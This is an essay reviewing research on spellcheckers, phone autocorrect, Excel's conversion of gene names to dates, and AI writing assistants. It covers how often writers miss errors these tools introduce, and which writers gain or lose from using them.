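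Zimmer found it hard to believe that a word list could include "Cupertino" but not "cooperation". Revealing Errors' *The Cupertino Effect* describes the evidence, a screenshot from about 1996 of Microsoft's email program Outlook Express, which used a word list from the publisher Houghton Mifflin. The checker treated the two halves of a hyphenated word as separate words, so it did not suggest "co-operation", and "Cupertino" was the only suggestion left.

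Many people accepted the suggestion "Cupertino". An article from NATO's Stabilisation Force, dated 14 May 2003, reported that "the Cupertino with our Italian comrades proved to be very fruitful". In the record of a European Central Bank press conference on 3 November 1998, a questioner asked about the limits of "this Cupertino". Zimmer found dozens of other cases in online documents from the UN, the EU, NATO and similar bodies.

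Some of the people most exposed to the problem had already fixed it in their own spellcheckers. The earliest use of the term cited in Word Spy's *Cupertino effect* is from September 2000, when a writer in the journal *Language Matters* said that most of her colleagues knew about the effect and that they had added "cooperation" to their checker's dictionary. This did not help writers elsewhere, and the NATO article appeared more than two years later.

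A record of a foreign ministers' meeting, published by the International Organization for Migration in November 2004, says that the Western Balkan countries asked to join a "system of diagonal copulation". The intended word was almost certainly "cumulation", a term from customs rules on the origin of goods. World Wide Words gives another example of the same effect, "Police denitrified the youths", which the Arlington Advocate, a local newspaper, printed in September 2006. According to Revealing Errors, this could happen if a writer left the first letter off "identified", because Word 97's only suggestion was "denitrified", which means stripped of nitrogen.

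The cause is less certain in the case of an October 2005 New York Times review that printed the comedian Stephen Colbert's new word "truthiness" as "trustiness". Zimmer points out that "trustiness" was Microsoft Word's first suggestion, which makes the checker a likely cause. But an editor who had never heard of "truthiness" might have made the same change without a spellchecker.

Collections like these can't show how often writers accept bad suggestions, because nobody recorded how many people saw "Cupertino" and rejected it. The collectors also looked for words that were absurd in context, so they would have missed most substitutions that made sense, such as "fanatic" for "frantic". The examples do show that even an absurd word can get past everyone who handles a document before publication.

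People also collect phone autocorrect errors, but these collections are less reliable because a screenshot of a private conversation is harder to check than a newspaper article. In a comment on Language Log's *Cupertinos in the spotlight* (2013), a reader wrote that the "damn you Autocorrect" jokes shared online were examples of the Cupertino effect, but that many were probably fabricated. Zimmer, who wrote the post, replied that he had called them the phone version of the effect in a 2011 column, where the creator of the website Damn You Autocorrect also responded to the charge of fabrication.

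### How a phone decides to replace a word

Autocorrect normally waits until the typist enters a space or a punctuation mark, then checks the finished word against a word list. In *The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed*, Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze (2020) built a simple version that behaved much like an Android phone of a few years earlier. When a typed word was not on its list of 40,000 common words, the program replaced it with the most likely word it could reach by inserting, deleting or substituting one or two letters.

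One participant typed "sholid" when copying a phrase containing "should". The program inserted "solid", which requires deleting only the "h", while "should" requires two changes. Another participant typed "ma" for "am". The program counted swapping two letters as two changes, so it inserted "man", which requires adding only one letter.

Newer keyboards also use the surrounding words and exactly where the finger landed to choose a correction. Their calculation resembles the noisy-channel method for confusable words, with finger slips as the main source of noise. Names remain a problem because a surname may be missing from the word list and close to a common word.

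Autocorrect can turn an obvious misspelling into a valid but wrong word, which is harder to find, as in the "sholid" example. In Alharbi's experiment, the wrong replacements were on average further from the intended word (1.85 letters) than what the person had typed (1.54 letters).

### How often typists catch a wrong replacement

Alharbi and colleagues recruited 170 people online and kept the data from 150. Each person used their own Android phone to copy out 30 short phrases taken from a collection of emails, with the researchers' autocorrect replacing the phone's own. Because the participants were copying, the researchers knew what each person had meant to type.

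The program replaced 1,238 words, about 3% of all the words typed. Of these replacements, 7%, or roughly 87, were wrong. The table groups the researchers' figures for what happened next.

| What the typist did about a wrong replacement | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Fixed it at once | 42% |
| Fixed it after typing one more word | 12% |
| Fixed it after typing more than one word | 2% |
| Fixed it when looking over the finished phrase | 8% |
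| Left it in the text | 36% |

Typists who caught a wrong replacement usually did so within a word of where it happened. Nearly four in five of the replacements that survived longer stayed in the text. The phrases averaged only about six words, and the correct version was on the screen throughout, so a full check would have taken seconds, but people spent an average of 1.25 seconds between their last keystroke and moving on.

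The researchers could not tell whether people overlooked the mistakes in that last group or saw them and didn't bother to fix them. Both are plausible, since the participants received a dollar for the whole task and had no interest in the phrases, and 60% said they had typed as fast as they could. People writing to their employer would have more reason to care about mistakes but no correct version to compare their text with.

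Wrong replacements by autocorrect accounted for very few of the errors that remained in the text. Participants submitted 4,500 phrases containing about 1,350 wrong words, an average of 0.30 per phrase. Autocorrect had inserted only around 31 of these words. It made about 1,150 correct replacements in the same phrases.

Participants took an average of 5.5 seconds to fix a wrong replacement, long enough to type about three words at their usual speed. The researchers concluded that autocorrect had no significant effect on overall typing speed. The statistics they printed (t = 5.15, p = 0.61) are inconsistent, since a t value that large would mean a highly significant difference. A misplaced decimal point would explain the mismatch, because a t value of 0.515 gives that p-value.

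Kneifel, Spaeth and Stuerzlinger (2022), in *Effects of Personality Type on Trust in Autocorrect and Preferences*, filmed 22 people typing on their own phones, and all of them corrected every error. The researchers suspected that their presence and the office setting contributed to this. Eighteen of the 22 kept autocorrect on, including seven who said they did not trust it. Some of these people apparently did not know they could turn it off, or could not find the setting.

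Kneifel and colleagues also cite a study by Palin and colleagues of 37,370 volunteers, in which people who used autocorrect typed faster than those who did not. Autocorrect may have helped them, or fast typists may be more likely to leave it on. Kneifel and colleagues add that 2.3% of errors went uncorrected, but the figure makes more sense as the share of the submitted text that was wrong, which is what an uncorrected error rate usually means in research on typing. It would then be about twice the 1.0% that Alharbi's participants left.

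Some typists rely on autocorrect to fix their errors, and Kneifel and colleagues describe people typing with "reckless abandon". Others type more cautiously. *The Limits of Expert Text Entry Speed on Mobile Keyboards with Autocorrect* (Banovic, Sethapakdi and colleagues, 2019) found that typists' dislike of making errors limited their speed, so they gained less from an accurate autocorrect than they could have. *Auto-Cucumber* (Alharbi and Stuerzlinger, 2022) found that autocorrect directly affected people's frustration and how mentally and physically demanding they found the task. That may be why people remember autocorrect's mistakes so well, even though it is right more than nine times out of ten.

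### Gene names that turn into dates

Spreadsheets also replace what people enter, and the resulting errors are unusually well documented in scientific publishing. Biologists refer to genes by short codes, some of which used to look like dates. When someone typed or imported the code SEPT2 into Microsoft Excel, the program turned it into 2 September.

Ziemann and colleagues (2016) searched the Excel files published with research articles and opened each suspect file to rule out false positives. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* reports that Excel had converted gene names in 987 files from 704 articles, or 19.6% of the articles that had gene lists in Excel. The problem affected 23 of 74 such articles in *Nature* and 21 of 152 in *BMC Bioinformatics*, whose contributors work with biological data by computer and should know the risk better than most.

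Five years later, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) repeated the search in *Gene name errors*, using articles published from 2014 to 2020. They found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 articles with gene lists (30.9%), although they had expected the publicity from the first survey to reduce such errors.

The second survey covered a broader set of journals and used better software, so the increase from 19.6% to 30.9% does not mean that scientists had become more careless. The software also recognised genes that had become five-digit numbers. Excel stores a date as a count of days since the start of 1900, so a SEPT2 entered in 2020 could end up as 44076. The researchers still concluded that the errors had kept accumulating after 2016 without slowing.

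A biologist may import thousands of rows at once and never look at a cell the software has changed, unlike a typist who watches a word change. Nothing marks the change, and the file still opens and sorts normally. Even people who know about the problem would have to remember it each time they opened a file.

Geneticists eventually renamed the SEPT, MARCH and DEC genes. GenomeSpot's *Gene name errors* (2021), by one of the researchers behind both surveys, attributes the change to press coverage of the 2016 article. SEPT2, for example, is now SEPTIN2, which Excel does not convert to a date. Microsoft later added a setting that turns off this kind of conversion, but users have to know it exists. The new names protect people who have never heard of the problem, though older files still contain the old ones.

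### Reviewing a language model's rewrite

*Beyond the Chat* (2023) points out that when a chatbot returns a fully revised draft, the writer has to compare it with the original mentally. In its survey of professional workers, 80% used chatbots to edit documents. Most of them (86%) worked the suggestions in by hand, but 17% copied the new version over unchanged. In a separate check of 200 documents that people had edited with a model's help, 28% contained minor factual errors and 12% major ones. Those were early models, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes.

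Language models asked only to correct grammar also change other things, as Abdulhai and colleagues found with the essays on self-driving cars. Whether this matters depends on whether the writer notices. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, in which 1,501 British adults each considered three political proposals. For each proposal, they rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph giving their opinion. A model then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and the participant had to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

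Participants made changes in only 23% of cases, mostly small ones. In 63% of cases they preferred the model's paragraph to their own, and about half of the time they said this was because it expressed their opinion better.

More than 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that a model had been involved. On scales from 0 to 100, the model's versions made the writers' opinions seem 4.5 points more extreme to them and the writers seem 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they would not want a model to make them seem more extreme.

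The model changed readers' impressions less when it was given the writer's full paragraph, which is the closest case to using a checker. Across 20 scales, the average shift was 6.0 points when the model was told to "improve" the paragraph and 4.8 when it was told to "rewrite" it, compared with 10.5 when it was given only the agreement rating.

Röttger and colleagues repeated the procedure with 669 new writers to test whether the first group hadn't known that models do this. Some of the new writers saw a warning before editing and again before choosing. One version said that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the paragraph or preferred it to their own, and the researchers concluded that ignorance was an unlikely explanation.

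That conclusion is fair about general knowledge, but a writer can believe that models exaggerate and still miss the exaggeration in a particular paragraph, especially when it averages a few points and no single sentence is plainly wrong. The experiment had no planted errors, so it cannot show how many changes the writers overlooked rather than saw and accepted. The writers also had little at stake, and some may have been content with a paragraph that was close enough.

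*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which students wrote career recommendations with an assistant built to favour gender stereotypes, with a neutral assistant, or with none. The biased assistant's stereotypes carried over into the students' texts. When asked afterwards, none of the 83 students who had used an assistant said they had noticed anything unusual in its suggestions. Students with the biased assistant and those with the neutral one also gave similar ratings of how much the software had influenced them. The question about suggestions was broad, though, and some students may have seen a stereotyped suggestion without thinking it unusual.

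People do notice when a text no longer sounds like them. Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without the chatbot rated theirs, but were just as satisfied with the result. Heavy users' essays were also 69% more likely to take a neutral position, though the researchers did not ask whether the users had noticed this. Because people chose how much to use the chatbot, those with weaker opinions may have been the ones who let it do the writing.

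Writers can also put some of their voice back. In an online study, 81 people edited a model's drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apology letters, and their edits made the drafts significantly more like their own unaided writing. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors who revised a model's answers to patients' questions found few outright mistakes but often changed the wording to sound more natural. Tone is probably easier to check than content because it shows in every sentence, while a single word may change the meaning.

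### Why a finished draft gets less scrutiny

Fluent writing may discourage checking. According to *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers who edited abstracts without knowing their origin thought the model-written ones were closer to ready for submission. They made substantially fewer edits to these abstracts and were more confident in those edits. The difference came mainly from properties of the text such as readability, and experience with AI had no detectable effect. Fewer edits could be the right response to a better-written abstract, but readability does not show whether the abstract describes the research correctly.

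Some writers don't feel they are making a choice when they accept a suggestion. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), where suggestions appeared directly in the editor, one participant described them as "more like a default". Participants kept suggestions they only loosely agreed with, some because the sentences were well made.

A writer can also stay focused on a draft's version of events while revising it. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) examined beginners revising a model's audio descriptions, which tell blind viewers what is happening in a film. One participant noticed that the draft for a scene from *Tangled* didn't mention that the heroine was hiding, and added this. But the new sentence still called her "the woman", as the draft had, instead of Rapunzel. The participant had clearly read the passage carefully, so skimming can't explain why the vague wording stayed.

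A writer who doesn't want to compare two drafts might ask another model to do it. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested this by changing one expression in each of 80 passages, such as "often" to "always" or "roughly" to "exactly". Four models compared each altered passage with the original and judged whether the meaning was the same. They then judged a version in which Gemma, one of the four, had reworded everything except the altered sentence. The table shows how many altered passages each model wrongly approved.

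| Model | Only one expression changed | Rest of the passage reworded too | Reworded, and the model has a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

All four models missed the change far more often in reworded passages. DeepSeek approved one passage while mentioning a "minor" shift from "often" to "always". The checklist, which listed kinds of changes to look for, such as those in certainty and frequency, removed most of the wrong approvals. It may also have made the models reject harmless paraphrases, but Kaliutau did not test any full paraphrases that kept the meaning.

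Kaliutau's judges were fairly small models, and the rewording often introduced other possible changes of meaning, so the passages differed in more than style. No one seems to have run the same test on people. It would be useful, because a single changed word is easy to spot when the rest of the passage is identical and much harder to spot when every sentence is different.

Marking the changes makes the comparison easier. The doctors in *Editing with AI* could also tell the model how to revise an answer, and five times it did not do exactly what they had asked. Highlighted changes helped them catch and correct such errors quickly. Without any review, small errors can build up. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) simulated 20 successive editing tasks with no person checking the results, and three of the strongest models then available corrupted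 an average of a quarter of each document.

Long sessions with a chatbot may also change how writers see their own ability. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) had 302 people write an argumentative essay with a model's help. After each exchange, participants rated how confident they were that they could finish the task alone and how much they trusted the model to support them. In general, confidence fell and trust rose. People whose confidence fell were more likely to ask the model to edit their text directly, while those who regained it asked more often for review and feedback.

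The researchers measured ratings, requests and authorship but did not count missed errors, so the study does not show whether these writers also checked the model's work less. Falling confidence could have led people to request edits, or seeing the model's edits could have lowered their confidence. Rating themselves after every exchange may also have affected some participants, since 19% said it distracted them or made them think harder about their choices.

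### Whom readers blame

Readers usually see only the finished text, and errors in it can count against the writer. In *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties*, 100 people rated short mock health-forum posts about multiple sclerosis with zero, two or five spelling errors. The errors made the posts seem slightly less trustworthy, and more errors lowered trust further.

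A 2005 experiment tested whether readers make allowances for spelling checkers. Each undergraduate read an essay that contained either homophone errors such as "there" for "their", misspellings that a checker would normally mark, or no spelling errors. The researchers told some students that the author had used a spelling checker, told others that the author had not, and told the rest nothing about it. The students thought less of the essay and of the author's abilities when it contained misspellings that a checker would have caught. When asked who was responsible, they said they would be more likely to blame the writer than the checker.

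The penalty for ordinary misspellings suggests that correcting marked words protects a writer's reputation, even if homophone errors remain. The students may have forgiven the homophones, or some may not have noticed them either. The experiment did not include words inserted by software. A reader may guess what happened on seeing that police "denitrified" a group of youths, but has no reason to suspect the software when "always" has replaced the writer's "often".

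## Which writers gain and which lose

Writers who use a checker correct more of the errors it marks, may overlook more of the errors it leaves unmarked, and introduce some errors by accepting false alarms. Writers who already find most errors on their own gain little from the marks and can lose a lot by reading less carefully, while poor spellers gain a lot from the marks and have little to lose.

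### A break-even calculation

The percentages in this example are invented to show how the three effects combine. Without a checker, a skilled writer corrects 85% of easy errors, the kind a checker marks, and 60% of hard ones, the kind it misses. With the checker on, the same writer corrects 95% of the easy errors but only 30% of the hard ones, and accepts 30% of the false alarms. A weak writer without a checker corrects 50% of the easy errors and 30% of the hard ones. With the checker on, the weak writer also corrects 95% of the easy errors and accepts 30% of the false alarms, and corrects 25% of the hard errors.

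Suppose a text contains 16 errors that the checker marks, four that it misses, and three correct passages that it flags by mistake. Without the checker, the skilled writer leaves

16 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.40 = 4.0 errors

and with it

16 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.70 + 3 × 0.30 = 4.5 errors.

The table adds the weak writer and a second text with five items of each kind, the mix in the 2005 experiment's letter.

| Writer | Text | Errors left, checker off | Errors left, checker on |
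|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 16 marked, 4 unmarked, 3 false alarms | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Skilled | 5 of each | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| Weak | 16 marked, 4 unmarked, 3 false alarms | 10.8 | 4.7 |
| Weak | 5 of each | 6.0 | 5.5 |

With the checker, the skilled writer leaves half an error more in the first text and two and a half more in the second, despite behaving the same way in both. The checker helps the weak writer on both texts, but far more on the first.

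More generally, let M, U and F be the numbers of marked errors, unmarked errors and false alarms. Let g be the rise in the share of marked errors that the writer corrects, l the fall in the share of unmarked errors, and a the share of false alarms the writer accepts. The checker reduces the number of errors when

M × g > U × l + F × a

For the skilled writer, g is 0.10 and both l and a are 0.30, so the condition becomes M > 3 × (U + F), meaning the checker has to make more than three correct marks for each error it misses or false alarm it raises. On the first text it needs more than 21 correct marks but makes 16. Even with no false alarms, it would have to catch more than 75% of the errors. For the weak writer, g is 0.45 and l is only 0.05, so nearly any usable checker meets the condition.

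The skilled writer's result on the first text is easy to reverse. If the writer rejected every false alarm, 3.6 errors would remain, and if the writer kept finding 60% of the unmarked errors, 3.3 would remain. Either change would make the checker worth using. The calculation also counts a wrong word as no worse than a misspelling, which probably makes the checker look better than it is.

Researchers have measured several of these rates, but mostly in different people doing different tasks. Students reading without software found 83% of misspellings in Harris and Perfetti's experiment and 88% in Burgoyne's, close to the assumed 85%. The assumed 60% for hard errors is less certain, because Burgoyne's students found 83% of valid-word errors while Harris and Perfetti's found only about half of the missing words. Language learners acted on more than half of the false alarms they saw, but this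 is poor evidence of what a skilled native speaker would do.

The size of l matters most for skilled writers, and it is also least certain for them. In the 2005 experiment, strong students missed about twice as many unmarked errors with the checker on, which could be a large loss or a small one, depending on how many they missed without it. If a writer misses 10% of hard errors alone and 20% with the checker, l is only 0.10. On the first text, that writer would leave 2.8 errors without the checker and 2.5 with it.

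### Poor spellers and writers with dyslexia

There is good evidence that weak writers gain from correct marks. In the college experiment in which poor spellers reported putting less effort into spelling, 64 students corrected errors in a prepared story and wrote a story of their own, with or without a spelling checker. On the prepared story, the checker raised the share of errors corrected more for poor spellers than for good ones. In their own stories, both groups made fewer misspellings with the checker but no fewer homophone errors, such as "witch" for "which".

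The poor spellers therefore benefited even though they said they tried less hard. The homophone result shows the limit of that benefit. It isn't evidence of lost vigilance, which would have produced more homophone errors with the checker on. The researchers concluded that poor spellers need a checker more than good spellers do, and may also be more likely to use it as their only proofreading.

Some writers, such as students with learning disabilities, have very little proofreading vigilance to lose. McNaughton and colleagues (1997) report in *Proofreading for Students With Learning Disabilities* that these students often spend their revision time on mechanical errors such as spelling but barely reduce the number of errors.

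In *Use of Spellcheck in Text Production by College Students with Dyslexia*, O'Rourke, Connelly and colleagues (2020) counted misspellings and valid-word errors separately. Eighteen students with dyslexia and 18 without, all at a British university, each wrote two 15-minute essays in Microsoft Word 2013, using the spelling checker for only one. The table gives errors as a share of all words.

| Students | Kind of error | Checker off | Checker on |
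|---|---|---|---|
| With dyslexia | Misspellings | 4.35% | 0.03% |
| With dyslexia | Valid-word errors | 0.39% | 0.98% |
| Without dyslexia | Misspellings | 0.82% | 0.17% |
| Without dyslexia | Valid-word errors | 0.35% | 0.32% |

With the checker, the students with dyslexia went from roughly 14 errors per essay to three. Students who scored worse on a separate spelling test left more misspellings in their essays when they wrote without the checker, but not when they used it.

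Their valid-word errors, however, more than doubled, from about one per essay to between two and three. O'Rourke and colleagues suspect that students sometimes picked the wrong suggestion from the list, or clicked the first one without reading it properly. One student wrote "mental arrhythmia", almost certainly meaning "mental arithmetic". If wrong choices caused the whole increase, about one in seven of the misspellings removed by the checker became wrong words.

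Lower vigilance may also have contributed. Another student with dyslexia who used the checker wrote "are time" for "our time", which looks like an unnoticed slip rather than a bad suggestion from the checker. The statistics reported for valid-word errors are also not fully reliable, because the researchers call a difference between the groups (F = 2.14) significant when it would not be with 36 students.

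The students without dyslexia are the better test of whether a checker harms skilled writers. With the checker on, their total errors fell from about three and a half per essay to one and a half, and their valid-word errors did not rise. If they had missed twice as many valid-word errors with the checker on, as the strong students did in 2005, the rate of those errors would have risen to about 0.7%.

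One possible reason is that the students were writing under a time limit. Those who had no time to reread either essay weren't proofreading carefully, so the checker had no vigilance to disrupt. They were also working on their own sentences, which contained few valid-word errors, and the researchers did not count missing words or grammatical slips. The result doesn't refute the 2005 finding, but it suggests that a checker poses less risk to a good speller who is drafting quickly than to one who is editing a finished letter.

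Younger writers have had more trouble with checkers. O'Rourke and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment by MacArthur and others, in which 27 American children aged 11 to 14 with learning disabilities revised essays they had written a week earlier. They corrected 9% of their spelling errors with a dictionary and 37% with the checker in an early version of Word. More than a third of the errors were valid words, which the checker could not mark. The children corrected about 58% of the misspellings it marked, compared with 95% in the invented example. For 42% of the marked words, the checker did not suggest the right spelling.

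The college students who used Word 2013 did much better, probably in part because its suggestions had improved. O'Rourke and colleagues also point out that people with dyslexia who reach university may have milder difficulties and spell words closely enough for the software to identify the intended word. It is much harder for the software to identify "varnished" from a child's "vrnegest".

Specialised software can help with the errors that spelling checkers miss. In *Proofreading Using an Assistive Software Homophone Tool*, students aged 13 to 15 with reading difficulties looked for homophone errors with a special tool, with only the homophones highlighted, or with no help. Students with the tool did significantly better than both other groups. Highlighting alone was less effective, perhaps because a student who sees "there" highlighted still has to know whether it should be "their".

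A checker may also free some writers to think about what they are writing. In *The effects of automatic spelling correction software*, Hiscox, Leonaviciute and Humby (2014) had university students with dyslexia type out a dictated text. The students understood the text better when autocorrect was on. The researchers suggest that autocorrect reduced the load on working memory, the limited information a person can hold in mind at once. Counting the errors left in a text would not measure this benefit.

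### Do checkers distract from content?

Figueredo and Varnhagen (2006), in *Spelling and grammar checkers*, found that checkers helped students correct surface errors and did not affect their other revisions. They were testing whether people who use checkers make fewer improvements to their arguments, as they might if correcting marked words takes up attention. The study included 25 first-year students, 20 English majors and 20 graduate students. Each revised two unfamiliar essays, one with spelling and grammar checkers and the other with a dictionary. The researchers had added both surface errors and errors of content to the essays.

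The software didn't mark the content errors, so this result is evidence against the idea that marks make people inattentive to everything else on the page. It is weaker evidence about valid-word errors, because a student who knows that software can't judge an argument has no reason to rely on it for that, but might well expect it to catch "role" for "roll". Looking words up in a dictionary also takes attention, so the comparison could hide a small distraction that both methods cause.

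In O'Rourke and colleagues' study, the checker also made no significant difference to the quality of students' essays. Raters scored the essays on a six-point scale after the researchers had corrected all the spelling. Both groups averaged slightly higher with the checker on, by less than a third of a point.

McCarthy, Roscoe and colleagues (2022), in *Automated writing evaluation*, ran a larger experiment with 119 high-school students, most of them native speakers of English. Each student wrote six persuasive essays in a tutoring program called Writing Pal, which gave advice on matters such as structure and evidence before the student revised. Half of the students, chosen at random, also had spelling and grammar checkers, which marked errors only when a student pressed a button.

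Before the students had received any other advice, the two groups' first drafts were equally good on every measure, including grammar and mechanics. After revision, the students with checkers had improved by 0.26 of a point on mechanics, compared with 0.02 for the others. The students with checkers also gained more on word choice, voice and the quality of their conclusions, but their overall essay ratings improved no more than the other group's.

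It's unclear why a spelling checker would lead to better conclusions. Perhaps students who fixed mechanical errors quickly had more of their ten minutes of revision left for the rest of the essay, or raters preferred conclusions with fewer mistakes. The result could also be due to chance, since the researchers examined nine aspects of the essays. None of these experiments found that checkers made the content worse.

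### When the checker is gone

Losing vigilance is different from losing spelling skill. Someone who misses "rolls" because Word didn't mark it may still know it should be "roles". To find out whether checkers erode that knowledge, researchers have to switch the checker off for everyone and compare people with different histories of using one.

To compare users of spell-checking tools with non-users, Wei and Nishimoto asked 88 native English speakers whether they used such tools in daily work or study, and 43 said yes. All 88 then took a dictation test of 50 commonly misspelled words without a checker. Afterwards, the test program underlined their errors in red, and they could click on each one to see the correct spelling. About five minutes later, they took the same test again.

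The researchers divided people into "high awareness" and "low awareness" groups by the share of their first-test errors that they had both clicked on and then spelled correctly in the second test. The table shows the average number of errors in the second test.

| Group | Said they used checkers | Said they did not |
|---|---|---|
| High awareness | 1.70 | 1.04 |
| Low awareness | 7.74 | 3.00 |

Using a checker made almost no difference for high-awareness writers, but low-awareness writers who used one made nearly five more errors than those who didn't. Wei and Nishimoto suggest that low-awareness writers accept corrections passively and so don't learn from them.

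The claim that the difference depends on awareness rests on an interaction with a p-value of .050. Wei and Nishimoto say in one place that this "approached" significance and elsewhere that it was significant. Their F value, 3.950, is just below the usual threshold for a sample of this size. That threshold is arbitrary, but a result this close to it needs to be replicated before anyone designs software around it. Scores in the low-awareness user group also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7.95, so a few very poor spellers among its 23 members could have strongly affected the result.

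"Awareness" is also a questionable name for what the researchers measured, because the program had already underlined every error and nobody had to notice one. People in the high-awareness group clicked on 98% of their errors, and those in the low-awareness group clicked on 19%. Some people in the low-awareness group may have known their spelling was wrong but not cared to study the answers in an online experiment.

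A more serious problem is that the measure of awareness uses the second test, which is also the outcome. People who corrected few of their errors were bound to have more left. This can produce the reported pattern even if checkers have no effect on anyone. Suppose that people who use checkers are simply worse spellers to begin with, and make ten errors in the first test where non-users make five. The high-awareness group corrected 92% of its errors on average and the low-awareness group 12%. If nothing else changed, the second test would look like this:

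| Group | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| High awareness | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Low awareness | 8.8 | 4.4 |

In this invented case, the original difference in spelling remains among people who didn't study their mistakes but almost disappears among those who did. Wei and Nishimoto acknowledge that poor spellers may be more likely to use checkers. They argue that this would have produced a difference in both groups, but the example shows why it need not. They also say they used the first test to control for ability, but the interaction analysis they describe does not include first-test scores.

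The researchers did not assign anyone to use or avoid a checker, and a yes-or-no question is a crude measure of a habit. Checking is on by default in Word, so some of the 45 people who answered no may have meant that they never deliberately ran a checker. Wei and Nishimoto say the design can't support strong causal claims. Their results are as consistent with weak spellers using checkers as with checkers weakening some people's spelling.

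### Learning from corrections

Experiments in which researchers decide who gets a checker are better evidence of its effect on spelling skill, and their results are more encouraging. In *Learning to spell in second grade using the spelling checker* (2007), Bosman and colleagues had Dutch second-grade pupils type words. Some pupils received no feedback, some were told only whether each word was right, and some also received suggestions for misspelled words. The pupils without feedback learned something, but those with feedback improved substantially more. Suggestions helped more with native Dutch words than with words of foreign origin, for which the checker's suggestions were worse.

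Adults can also learn from a checker without intending to. Lin, Liu and Paas (2017), in *Effects of spell checkers on English as a second language students*, compared red underlines alone, underlines with a list of suggestions, underlines with a dictionary, and no help. They randomly divided 88 Taiwanese university students between the four conditions, and each student proofread a text containing 23 common misspellings, according to Blázquez-Carretero and Woore (2021) in *Can a 'pedagogical' spellchecker improve spelling accuracy in L2 Spanish?*

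In later tests, the three groups that had seen underlines were better at detecting errors than the group that had not, even when the errors appeared in a different context. A day later, the students who had used suggestions or a dictionary were also better at correcting errors. Those who had seen only underlines were no longer significantly better at this, presumably because an underline shows that a word is wrong but not how to spell it.

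This more likely shows that students had learned about particular words than that checkers improve vigilance. Someone who has learned that a spelling is wrong will recognise it next time without searching any harder. One day is also too short to show the effect of years of use.

Blázquez-Carretero and Woore tested a checker designed to teach. They randomly assigned 107 people learning Spanish to three groups, and 82 of them completed the main tests. On five consecutive days, the participants typed dictated sentences. One group had no feedback, one used Word, and one used a program that explained each error it recognised. For "differente", this program gave the correct form, "diferente", and added that no Spanish word contains a double f.

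Everyone then took a test without any checker. Out of 26 targeted spellings, average errors fell from 11.0 to 4.7 in the group that had used the explanatory checker, from 11.7 to 8.4 in the Word group and from 10.5 to 8.8 in the group that had received no feedback. The explanatory checker group did significantly better than the other two, while the Word group did not do significantly better than the group with no feedback. The researchers had planned to retest everyone a week later but had lost almost half of the original sample by then, so it is unclear whether the benefit lasted.

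Word automatically corrected half of the targeted errors and underlined the other half. The Word group improved significantly only on the underlined ones, and Blázquez-Carretero and Woore inferred that autocorrect prevents people from noticing their mistakes and learning from them. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. The published table seems to have swapped two of the final averages, since the figures add up to the totals only if the Word and explanatory groups exchange places. With that change, errors fell by these percentages:

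| Group | Errors that Word autocorrects | Errors that Word underlines |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 9% | 24% |
| Word | 16% | 38% |
| Explanatory checker | 49% | 67% |

All three groups, including the two that did not use Word, improved more on the errors in the right-hand column. Those spellings may have been easier to learn. The gap was a little wider for the Word group, but the researchers did not test whether chance could explain that difference. It is safer to conclude that a brief explanation taught people much more than Word's corrections did.

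None of these experiments found that a checker made spelling worse than no feedback, but they tested children and language learners, who still had many words to learn. They don't show whether adults who already spell well slowly forget how after years of accepting corrections. The 2005 experiment offers a little indirect evidence on vigilance. Its strong students had probably used Word with the checker on for years, yet they were good at finding errors as soon as it was off, which suggests the habit had not permanently stopped them from proofreading.

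A gradual loss of spelling skill would be hard to detect by comparing the same person's work with the checker on and off. Suppose the skilled writer in the invented example slowly declined to the level of the weak one. That person once left 4.0 errors in the first text without the checker, and now leaves 10.8 without it and 4.7 with it. A test at that point would show that the checker removes more than half of the writer's errors, but not that the writer once left fewer errors without it than they now leave with it.

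## Ways to keep writers checking

The simplest way to stop relying on a checker is to turn it off. When The Daily Northwestern covered Galletta's experiment in 2003, the director of a university writing centre said she told her students to turn off the grammar check, which she found "fairly useless". That may have been good advice for confident writers using the software of the time, but turning a checker off also removes its correct marks, which poor spellers need most. Other remedies are meant to keep writers vigilant without removing the marks. Researchers have tested only a few of these on text, and most advice about proofreading routines is based on experience or common sense.

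### Warning labels

Galletta's team ended the 2005 paper by suggesting, half seriously, a warning label for office software. They doubted one would ever appear and hoped a checker's more obvious mistakes would make people wary instead.

A warning label might help writers who think that a page without underlines has no errors. It would do less for those who know better but are tired, in a hurry or busy with the marks. A label reading "does not reliably detect wrong words such as 'role' for 'roll'" would be more useful than "may contain mistakes", because writers most need to know that the checker is much worse at finding valid-word errors than ordinary misspellings. An overall accuracy figure could even do harm, since people in Kunar's cancer-detection experiment did worse when they had one.

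No one seems to have compared writers who saw such a label with writers who did not. The closest test is an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which warnings about AI-written political paragraphs had no reliable effect on how often people edited them. Other researchers warned all their participants. Lavolette's students had seen examples of the checker's mistakes and still made changes in response to 56% of its false alarms. This shows that a warning is not enough, though the students might have done worse without one.

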